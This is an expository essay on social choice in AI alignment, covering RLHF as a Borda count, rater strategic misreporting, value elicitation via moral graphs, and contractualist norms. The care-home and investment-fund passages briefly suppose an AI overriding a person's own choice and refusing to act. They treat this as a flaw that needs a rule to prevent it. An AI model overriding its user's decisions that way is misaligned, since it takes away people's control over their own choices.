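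Allowing beliefs to be vague does not fully solve the problem of disagreement either. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* describes a result in which each person has a range of probabilities, and the AI's range must lie within the overlap of the ranges of everyone with positive weight. If one resident puts the chance of a flood at 10 to 30% and another at 20 to 50%, the AI can use 20 to 30%. If the second resident instead says 40 to 50%, the ranges don't overlap, so at least one of the two gets no weight.

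### Pooled training as an election

Developers who pool comparisons from many raters don't explicitly choose how to weight the raters' preferences, but their training method still applies a voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that the method ranks answers by Borda count, which scores each answer by how often it beats the others.

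At the best fit, the reward model predicts that each answer will win as many comparisons as it actually won. An answer with a higher score has more predicted wins, so the scores rank the answers by their actual wins. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair is equally common. As *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out, the result also requires that each answer can receive any score independently of the others. Real reward models score new answers by their similarity to old ones, so they match the Borda count only approximately.

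*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank them red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. Across all pairwise comparisons, red wins 7, blue 6 and green 2, so training favours red even though a majority prefers blue to each of the others.

This isn't obviously a mistake, because nobody ranks red last and two people rank blue last. The influence of green, which nobody ranks first, is harder to defend. Without green, blue beats red by 3 to 2. The winner among good answers can therefore depend on which bad ones the developer included.

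Following the majority on every pair would avoid this, but majority preferences can form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A), which no set of scores can represent. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result by Liu and colleagues that the probability of a cycle somewhere in the data approaches 1 as the number of raters grows.

### Sixty mild preferences against forty strong ones

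Siththaranjan and colleagues also describe a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grants less, which saves most users a little time but may deprive poorer students of the chance to afford college.

Suppose 60 students prefer answer A, which leaves out the grants, by 1 unit each. The other 40 prefer answer B, which explains them, by 5 units each. If all the students choose what they prefer, then

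score gap learned from choices = log(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41 in favour of A

difference in total welfare = 60 × 1 − 40 × 5 = −140, so B is better by 140.

More comparisons wouldn't help. If the 60 each preferred A by 5 units and the 40 each preferred the alternative by 1, they would make exactly the same choices, but A would be better by 260 units in total. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that no method using only such comparisons can always recover the option with the highest average utility.

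The result changes if people sometimes choose the option they like less, because they do this more often when they care little. Under the Bradley-Terry model, with the given utilities, 73% of the 60 choose A and fewer than 1% of the 40 do. A's share is then 0.6 × 0.73 + 0.4 × 0.007 ≈ 0.44, so training correctly favours B. If we multiply every utility difference by β = 5, people choose much more consistently, so their choices reveal less about how strongly they feel, and A's share returns to almost 60%.

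*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how bad this can get by dividing the best achievable average utility by the average a training method achieves in the worst case, with utilities on a scale from 0 to 1. If each person makes one comparison, this ratio is at least about β/2 for any method. At β = 10, no method can guarantee more than about a fifth of the best achievable average. For RLHF, the ratio is at least about β when the model can move freely from its starting point, and it can grow exponentially with β when a limit keeps the model close to that point. These are worst cases, not estimates for any existing chatbot.

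A newer method, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other mixture beats in head-to-head votes. In the colour example it would choose blue. If the students choose without error, however, it still chooses A, because a better voting rule can't make up for missing information about how much people care.

### When errors cancel and when they compound

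Ignorance does the least damage when people make their mistakes independently. Nicolas de Condorcet's jury theorem concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them right, where each voter independently has the same probability p of choosing the right one. As voters are added, the chance that the majority is right approaches one if p is above one half and zero if p is below one half.

If 101 people vote independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, that falls to about 2%. So the majority of a large group is almost always wrong when its members are slightly misinformed.

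We could count a vote on a preference as right if it matches what the person would choose with accurate information. This makes sense for a vote on which medicine to stock, but not for a vote between red and blue. Seth Baum notes that anyone who trusts an AI's ethics because it draws on a wise crowd needs a standard for judging whether the results are better. That standard can't be the crowd's own opinion, or the argument would be circular.

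The theorem fails if the voters share a source of error. Suppose 101 people all follow the same news programme, which is right about a question three times out of four. Each is right 70% of the time when the programme is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong. Each voter's overall chance of being right is

0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.6,

as before. But now the majority almost always sides with the programme, so it is right about 75% of the time instead of 98%. Asking a million people who watch it would not raise this figure. A survey of 10,000 people has a margin of error of about one percentage point, but that margin covers only the luck of who was in the sample. It does not cover a false story that all of them heard. Propaganda is worse still, because someone has chosen the direction of the error.

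When some people's preferences are missing, an otherwise tolerable error can change the outcome. Suppose a decision affects 1,000 people and, if well informed, 600 would choose B and 400 would choose A.

- If a false rumour moves 80 of the 600 to A, B still wins by 520 to 480.
- If the survey instead misses 150 of the 600 because they are offline, B still wins by 450 to 400.
- If the survey misses those 150 and the rumour moves 80 of the remaining 450, A wins by 480 to 370.

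The two faults would partly cancel if the people offline were mostly supporters of A. But designers can't count on this, because the same disadvantage often causes both faults. The widows of Singur, for example, reported little illness, and a survey that people had to travel to would probably also have missed many of them.

### Weights, vetoes and exclusions

Designers could give better-informed people more weight. In Condorcet's setting, if voters differ in reliability and neither answer is more likely beforehand, the best rule gives each vote a weight of log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the voter's chance of being right. Someone who is right 90% of the time gets 2.20, someone who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, and someone who guesses gets zero. One 90% voter would then outvote five 60% voters, whose weights total 2.03. This rule is good for predicting whether a medicine works but poor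 for deciding whether its side effects are worth bearing, because a pharmacist can know a lot about the medicine without knowing how much a patient minds feeling sick.

Weighting preferences by stake would correct the students' case, since the 40 have five times as much to gain. But if designers ask people how much they care, everyone has a reason to exaggerate. Designers could use evidence such as family income instead, but they would have to decide what counts as a stake. A man who is furious about what his neighbour reads has a strong preference, but most people would say he has little at stake. Including his fury also raises the problem of double counting, since the neighbour's interests are already in the sum.

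A veto protects people whose interests might be sacrificed under any method of adding up preferences. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, take up Sen's idea that each person should have the final say on certain matters. For instance, someone who thinks nudity is wrong could have her own phone block nude pictures, whatever other users think. They would also consider giving a veto in shared systems to a doctor or to someone representing the people affected.

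Sen showed in 1970 that such rights can conflict with the Pareto condition. A prude would most like nobody to read *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, but would rather read it himself than let a lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, and would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each man decides for himself whether to read it, the lewd man reads the book, even though both would prefer that the prude read it.

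Vetoes also favour the status quo. If 100 people each have an independent 5% chance of objecting to a proposal, it passes only 0.6% of the time. A milder rule limits how much anyone may lose. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows how to maximise total welfare within such limits, measuring each person's gain or loss against a random choice between the options. Compared with a coin toss, A leaves each of the 40 students 2.5 worse off and B leaves each of the 60 only 0.5 worse off, so a limit of 1 rules out A. But the method needs everyone's utilities on a common scale, which choices alone don't provide.

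The last remedy excludes malicious preferences. Suppose 900 people each get 1 unit of pleasure from jokes that humiliate ten others, who lose 50 each. The net gain is 900 − 500 = 400, so an AI that maximised the total would tell the jokes. Harsanyi would leave out the pleasure because it comes from malice. Robert Goodin defended such filtering in *Laundering Preferences* (1986). He contrasted it with rights, which limit what a government may do after it has counted everyone's preferences. He argued that utilitarians have their own reasons to filter, because people sometimes wish they did not have certain preferences, and having to argue in public already discourages people from voicing their worst ones.

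Excluding a preference is less drastic than excluding the person who holds it, because her other interests, such as getting medical care, still count. But ratings don't show why people like a joke, and some of the 900 may like these for their wordplay. Seth Baum, discussing whether to exclude "antisocial" people altogether, notes that ideas of madness have changed dramatically over time, so today's idea of who is unfit may also be wrong.

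### Who sets the filter?

Each of these remedies gives power to whoever decides how it works. In the students' case, whoever sets the rule can get almost any result:

| Rule | One way to apply it | Another way to apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Count only informed votes | A quiz on college rankings, which 40 of the 60 and 10 of the 40 pass: A wins | A quiz on student finance, which 10 of the 60 and 30 of the 40 pass: B wins |
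| Weight by stake | Stake means effect on education: B wins | Stake means time spent using the chatbot, equal for all: A wins |
| Veto | For anyone who would lose more than 3: B wins | For anyone who would lose anything: neither passes |
| Exclude malice | Avoiding the subject of grants counts as contempt for the poor: B wins | It counts as convenience: A wins |

The objection is correct, but it also applies to unfiltered counting. Whoever recruits the students and writes the answers influences the result too, as green did in the colour example. The objection is therefore a reason to publish the filter and choose it before anyone knows which side it will help, not a reason to go without one.

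Seth Baum developed this point in a later paper on deliberate rigging. According to its summary, GCRI's *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, all three of the choices he identified are open to abuse. (GCRI is the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which he directs.)

- Designers can rig standing by excluding groups who disagree with them.
- They can rig measurement with loaded questions. The ballot for the Nazis' 1938 referendum on annexing Austria had a larger circle for "yes" than for "no".
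- They can rig aggregation by counting some people more than others, as politicians do when they draw electoral districts to suit themselves.

The result may still look like deference to society. Outsiders can also interfere by pressuring the designers, feeding the system misleading data or even changing who makes up society, through fertility policy or genocide. Baum counts the campaign for women's suffrage as a good manipulation, since it changed who had standing. Telling good manipulations from bad ones takes an ethical judgement that can't come from the vote itself.

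### Raters who misreport

The people giving feedback may also misreport their preferences to influence the result, and the Borda count rewards this. In the colour example, if two of the three people who like blue best pretend to rank red last, red's wins fall from 7 to 5, and blue comes first with 6.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines methods that estimate each rater's preferences and then combine them. It proves that, with one such method, a single dishonest rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad by claiming to care strongly about a feature of the answers that nobody, including her, cares about.

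A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that with k raters, any strategyproof method may achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible total. The reason is an old voting theorem that a strategyproof rule must follow a single voter or choose between a fixed pair of options, though it may select the voter or the pair at random.

Wojtowicz and colleagues consider the random version, in which the AI acts on the preferences of one person drawn at random. Nobody gains by lying, and when everyone agrees, the AI does what they want. In the students' case, B would win 40% of the time, which is better for total welfare than a majority vote but worse than always choosing B. A malicious rater would also get her way whenever she was drawn.

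Kleine Buening and colleagues propose using the median of people's estimated preferences instead. Suppose five raters value politeness at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. If the fifth claims 100, the average rises from 3 to 22, but the median stays at 3. Under further assumptions, this method is approximately strategyproof and approaches the best result as the number of raters and the amount of data increase. But the median resists exaggeration by ignoring how extreme answers are, even when they are sincere. In the students' case, the median student prefers A by 1, so A wins however much the grants matter to the other 40.

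These proofs show what dishonest raters could do, but not how often they do it. A contractor paid per answer has little reason to rate dishonestly. Someone rating a chatbot's answers about an election or her employer has more reason to, and users taught the chatbot Tay obscenities without being paid.

### Moral and social aggregation

Kevin Baum and Slavkovik distinguish two senses of "aggregation". Moral aggregation combines the considerations that bear on an option, such as its consequences and people's rights, into one evaluation. Social aggregation combines the judgements or preferences of different people.

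Their example is a system deciding whether to remove a post containing the 1972 photograph of Phan Thi Kim Phúc, a naked child fleeing a napalm attack in Vietnam. They give two reasons to leave it up, that it is a historical document and that it is in the public domain, and one reason to remove it, the child's dignity. If the system requires at least two favourable considerations for an option, it can leave the post up but not remove it. If a single unfavourable consideration rules out an option, it can do neither.

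A company that can't settle this might ask its users to vote. But it would still have to decide whether Kim Phúc, who is alive, should count for more than a stranger, and whether to count people who don't know what the photograph shows. Baum and Slavkovik conclude that social aggregation only moves moral aggregation elsewhere, often out of sight. They would still use votes if designers state their assumptions and let others challenge and revise them.

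A defender of voting can reply that moving the disagreement is sometimes progress. Two people who will never agree about the photograph may still agree that Kim Phúc should have a veto, or that a panel of users should hear the arguments before voting. That agreement would rest on reasons each can accept, which is what contractualists look for, rather than on the sum of what each wants.

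## Should an AI be aligned with something other than preferences?

Adding up people's preferences about the photograph leaves out the reasons they could give each other. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think this weakens every attempt to align AI with preferences, even when the AI serves only one person.

### Preferences and the reasons behind them

On their account, people construct preferences from values and reasons, roughly in three steps. For example, a woman choosing a care home for her father judges each home by several standards, such as safety, cost and how often she could visit. She weighs these judgements as far as she can, and then she chooses. An AI that records only that she preferred home B to home A can't predict what she would think of a new home C, but it could make a good guess if it also recorded that she picked B because she could visit every day.

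Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that expected utility theory, the mathematics behind most preference-based methods, covers how to pursue the preferences one has but not which preferences are worth having. It doesn't settle how to value an animal's life, or when a democracy may give up some equality for efficiency. People argue about such questions by giving reasons, and a preference that rests on bad reasons can be a mistake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are information about what an AI should aim at, not the aim itself. Hausman and McPherson said much the same about preferences and welfare, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' argument also covers moral and social values.

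The care home example shows a gap in the argument. The daughter's choice came from her values, but she also weighed them herself, and perhaps an AI should respect her verdict rather than just her values. An AI that aimed directly to serve her values might calculate that home A serves them better and book it. To rule this out, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues need a further norm that an assistant should leave hard choices to the person it assists.

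### Norms that suit a role

They propose that each AI system follow norms suited to its role, agreed by the people it affects. A self-driving car should obey the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should behave as a good assistant would. They leave the details for society to decide, but suggest that a good assistant

- stays uncertain about what a person wants, and doesn't assume that her preferences in one setting carry over to another
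- accepts that some choices have no best answer, and helps her make an informed one
- understands that her values can matter more than a passing request, and lets them develop without manipulating them
- respects other people, and may refuse to harm them for her.

They claim that feedback training already works this way, because raters mostly judge answers against a standard, although developers describe the training as learning preferences. The difference matters when a rater marks a confident but false medical answer as helpful. If her rating is a preference, the reward model should learn it, but if it is a judgement about helpfulness, it is wrong and the developer should correct it.

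They are right about what raters are asked, but training doesn't correct the ratings, because the Bradley-Terry model fits the same scores to the same clicks whichever description is true. A developer who accepts their view would have to change the process, for example by having doctors check the medical ratings.

### How researchers define values

Most researchers don't describe their work in these terms. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) and found that 79% neither defined nor described values. 82% of the papers used preferences in place of values, while 9% based values on principles. The method maximised some form of utility in 87% of the papers, and 91% didn't identify whose values the AI should follow.

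These figures cover only part of the field. Smart and colleagues sampled papers published from 2016 to 2024 that cited at least one of four well-known papers, including the InstructGPT paper. All four are about training assistants or learning from human feedback, so it is unsurprising that most of the sampled papers maximise a learned reward. The sample also excludes work on alternatives published after 2024.

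Some of the percentages are more reliable than others. Two readers assessed each paper, and they agreed 75% of the time on whether it defined values. That is only slightly better than chance, since two people who each answered "no" at random 79% of the time would agree 67% of the time. The readers agreed more often, 86% of the time, on whether a paper relied on preferences or principles. A separate review of 172 papers, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), broadly supports these results, finding that definitions of value alignment were diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing.

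### Asking people for their values

If preferences come from values, researchers could ask people about their values directly. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, tried this with 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation. They define a value as a set of things a person pays attention to when choosing that matter to her beyond their usefulness. For example, when she chooses a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend, she might look for one that is open and intimate, but only the intimacy reflects a value.

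The study had four steps:

1. Each participant picked one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. A Christian girl asks whether to have an abortion, a parent asks how to make a 10-year-old do his homework, and someone asks what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 used.
2. A chatbot running on GPT-4 interviewed the participant about what an AI should consider when answering. If she offered a slogan, such as "Abortion is murder", it asked about choices she had made herself. It then summarised her value on a card.
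3. GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from one participant's value to another's. Each participant read three and said whether the person had become wiser.
4. Where a majority said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. They call the resulting network a moral graph.

They used PageRank, the algorithm Google devised to rank web pages, to find the wisest values. Suppose one arrow leads from value B to value A and another from A to D. A and D each receive one arrow, so counting arrows would rank them equally. PageRank also passes B's support through A to D, so with its usual settings D scores 0.47, A 0.34 and B 0.18.

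The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. Of the participants, 89.1% felt well represented, and 89% thought their own value was placed fairly. The researchers also examined 60 conversations in which participants said they had considered or had an abortion. The value these participants expressed most often, "informed autonomy", rose in the PageRank order as more people took part, but fell slightly when the researchers counted only direct votes. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the method can find expertise without anyone choosing experts beforehand, though it is a single case.

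The approval figures are less impressive than they look. Participants judged whether their value's position in the graph was fair after seeing only that value and two of its neighbours. GPT-4 also wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, so participants may have agreed partly because the stories were persuasive. Researchers could measure this effect by showing other participants an equally persuasive story in which the same person changes in the opposite direction. The study covered only one country. The researchers had also not yet trained a model on the graph, so it is unknown whether people would like such a model's answers.

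Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), including all three researchers from the moral graph study, turn the approach into a research programme in *Full-Stack Alignment*. They want AI systems and institutions to use "thick models of value", which are structured records of what people value and why. Such a record might show whether someone puts her career before her family out of ambition or because of social pressure.

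Edelman and colleagues suggest four ways to keep other things out of the record. Designers can exclude whatever is only a means to something else, such as acquiring wealth. They can require a link to real practices or moral experience. They can check that a norm does what norms are for, such as helping people cooperate on terms they can justify to each other. Finally, they can accept a new value only if it improves on an old one, for example by correcting an omission. The researchers compare these rules to a grammar, which restricts the form of a sentence but not its subject matter. They acknowledge that the work is still mostly theoretical.

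The rules are less neutral than the rules of a grammar. The moral graph study contrasts following a religious leader's word with a value about finding people with more wisdom and life experience. Someone who obeys scripture because she believes God wrote it may think the second version leaves out her reason for obeying. But participants whose first answers sounded ideological felt as well represented as everyone else.

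### Written principles and lists of needs

A developer could instead write down principles in advance. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model compares possible answers against a short list of principles, and its verdicts replace some of the human ratings. Anthropic later drew up a version with members of the public, who contributed principles such as "The AI should be fun". Klingefjord and colleagues argue that such principles are vague and that nothing determines which one takes priority.

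Edelman and colleagues give the example of a student who asks for the answers to a take-home exam. An AI told to be helpful could give him the answers so that he passes, refuse so that he learns, or explain the ideas and leave the answers to him. The criticism applies more to short lists of principles than to Claude's current constitution, in which Anthropic explains many of the principles and asks the model to weigh them. Longer explanations give the model more guidance, but it still has to interpret them.

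On objective accounts, an AI should promote people's needs or capabilities, regardless of what they ask for. Edelman and colleagues cite Alex London and Hoda Heidari, who define the benefits of AI assistance in terms of people's capabilities. This lets them distinguish trivial help from help that advances someone's plans for her life. For example, teaching a man to read a contract lets him do things he couldn't do before, while choosing a film for him saves him a minute. The designer must decide which capabilities to promote, which was also the difficulty with the deaf man who had no wish to hear.

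### Three hard cases

Three people from earlier examples show how the candidates differ. One is the woman who misread the fees of an investment fund before asking her AI to buy it. Another is Dana, who now asks for clips of people shouting because a recommender made her like them. The third is someone who will live in the wooded valley in 200 years.

| The AI follows | Misread fees | Dana's new taste | Future resident |
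|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | Buys the fund | Supplies clips | Has nothing to follow |
| Norms for an assistant | Explains the fees, then lets her decide | Must not manipulate her, but may supply clips if she asks | Protects her if the people who agreed the norms included her |
| Values and reasons | Asks what the savings are for | Asks what she wants from an evening | Can use only living people's values |
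| Written principles | Explains the fees if honesty is on the list | Depends on whether a principle covers past manipulation | Protects her if a principle mentions her |
| Needs and capabilities | Protects her from serious loss | Objects only if clips displace something she needs | Protects her water, health and range of choices |

Mistakes about facts cause the least trouble. The woman wants her savings to grow, and every alternative gives the AI a reason to tell her about the fees. An AI that aimed only to meet her needs might also refuse to buy the fund, so it would need a rule about when to accept her decision.

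With Dana, preventing manipulation is much easier than repairing it. A norm or written principle can forbid a recommender from changing her taste for its own benefit, even if she would be glad of the change afterwards. But an assistant that starts helping her a month later has to decide whether to treat the new taste as hers. Asking for her reasons helps if she says she watches to unwind and then notices that the clips leave her tense, but if she just enjoys them, her reasons support the new taste.

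A thoroughly indoctrinated person can also give reasons. The obedient wife in Friedman's example might tell the interviewer that she looks for ways to honour her husband's wishes, and that doing so is part of living well. Her answer would meet the moral graph study's definition of a value. The graph can correct for one woman's upbringing if other participants decide that a different value is wiser, but it can't correct for an upbringing that most participants shared. A list of capabilities that included control over one's own life would still protect her, although she might resent it.

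### People who cannot negotiate

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call their view contractualist, because it bases norms on agreement. They think its main benefits are practical. Developers, companies and governments want different things, but all can gain from rules that limit the harm their systems do to each other. Agreeing on such rules is easier than agreeing on how to compare everyone's preferences, and each party has a reason to follow them if breaking them would leave it worse off.

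This argument works only for parties who can penalize those who break the rules. Neither the future resident of the valley nor a hen can withdraw cooperation, sue or vote. If living people agree to build a town that leaves the valley's water undrinkable in 2226, the rule may suit all of them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow an AI to follow norms that people would hypothetically agree to, so absent parties could be included. But this doesn't settle who takes part in the hypothetical negotiation or what bargaining power they have.

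Thomas Scanlon's contractualism depends less on power. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argues that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle that permitted it. Nobody has to actually reject it, and he counts people who will exist in the future. For beings that can't assess reasons, he had suggested in *Contractualism and Utilitarianism* (1982) that we could imagine justifying our actions to a trustee acting for them. A trustee for the valley could object to undrinkable water without knowing anything about the residents' tastes.

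The non-identity problem seems to defeat this objection, since particular residents may owe their existence to the town. Scanlon can reply by appealing to what he calls generic reasons, which anyone in a given position would have. Whoever lives in the valley in 2226 will have a reason to object to poisoned water, so the trustee speaks for anyone in that position rather than for a particular person. Rahul Kumar developed this reply in *Who Can Be Wronged?* (2003). It remains disputable whether someone whose life is worth living can reasonably reject a principle without which she would never have lived.

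In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls asks how much each generation should save for the next. He imagines people choosing principles without knowing who they are. They know they all belong to the same generation, but not which one. Suppose each generation that saves gives up 10 and the next one receives 15. If every generation saves, the first loses 10 and each later one gains 5 overall. But self-interested people could still refuse to save, because their decision can't change what earlier generations left them.

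Rawls first dealt with this by assuming that people care about their descendants, which makes future people depend on the choosers' concern for them. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he required people to choose a principle that they would want all earlier generations to have followed. If they refused to save, their predecessors would have refused too, and they would lose 15 unless they were the first generation. He did not want saving to increase forever. Once a society had secure and just institutions, it would mainly have to maintain them.

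Rawls's savings principle gives an AI a reason to leave future people enough, but it helps less in deciding what to leave, since people who grew up near woods would want their predecessors to leave them different things than people who grew up in a town would. Trustees, like other proxies, can speak more reliably about needs than about tastes. They can also object to a hen's pain, while the savings principle does nothing for animals, because animals inherit no institutions and save nothing for their successors.

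### Who chooses the norms?

A preferentist, who thinks an AI should satisfy preferences, can point out that somebody has to choose the content of each of these alternatives. Anthropic wrote its constitution. Klingefjord and colleagues chose the three questions and the definition of wisdom, and a majority of participants chose the arrows. Somebody must draw up the list of capabilities and appoint the trustee. All of these people choose what they prefer, so the alternatives seem to replace the preferences of many users with those of a few designers. On this view, openly counting everyone's preferences would be more honest.

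People choose the norms, but their preference for a norm doesn't make it right. Suppose a hospital committee sets the maximum dose of a painkiller at 40 milligrams, then learns that the manufacturer falsified the trials and that anything above 20 is dangerous. The members will say their limit was wrong, even though it was the one they preferred. Their preference was unreliable evidence about which dose is safe. Similarly, if a company bribed a panel to drop a rule against manipulating users, few preferentists would conclude that manipulation had become acceptable.

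Edelman and colleagues argue that preferences can't determine which information is enough or which influences are distortions, so a preferentist who counts only informed and unbribed preferences needs some other standard to pick them out. They add that even asking about preferences requires some theory of value. To find out whether a man values integrity, a researcher might ask whether he would keep a promise when doing so would hurt him, and she has to know what integrity is to think of that question. This shows that she needs ideas about values to discover his preferences, but not that the values have more authority than the preferences.

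A stricter preferentist can deny that anything matters beyond preferences. On this view, 20 milligrams is the right limit because patients want to live more than they want stronger pain relief, and every good reason rests on something that somebody wants. This position is consistent, but it doesn't support training an AI to satisfy whatever preferences people express, because the committee's vote is still only evidence of what patients want most deeply. The two sides would still disagree where no deeper preference exists. If everyone remained indifferent to hens after full reflection, this preferentist would have to count the hens' own wants or leave them unprotected, while someone who appeals to needs could object to the hens' suffering directly.

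The preferentist is right about matters of taste. If a woman prefers jazz to opera, her preference needn't be evidence of anything else, and an assistant needn't ask for her reasons before playing a record. The preferentist is also right to warn about power. Calling a company's principles "values" gives them no extra authority, and each alternative to preferences still requires decisions about whom to consult and how to combine their answers.

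But people can challenge a norm by disputing the reasons given for it, which they can't do with a bare preference. A patient whom nobody consulted can discredit the limit by showing the hospital committee that the trials were false. If the committee had only counted votes, she could have added only one vote. A trustee for people in 2226 has no votes to add, but can still show that the plan for the valley relies on a mistaken forecast of its water supply.
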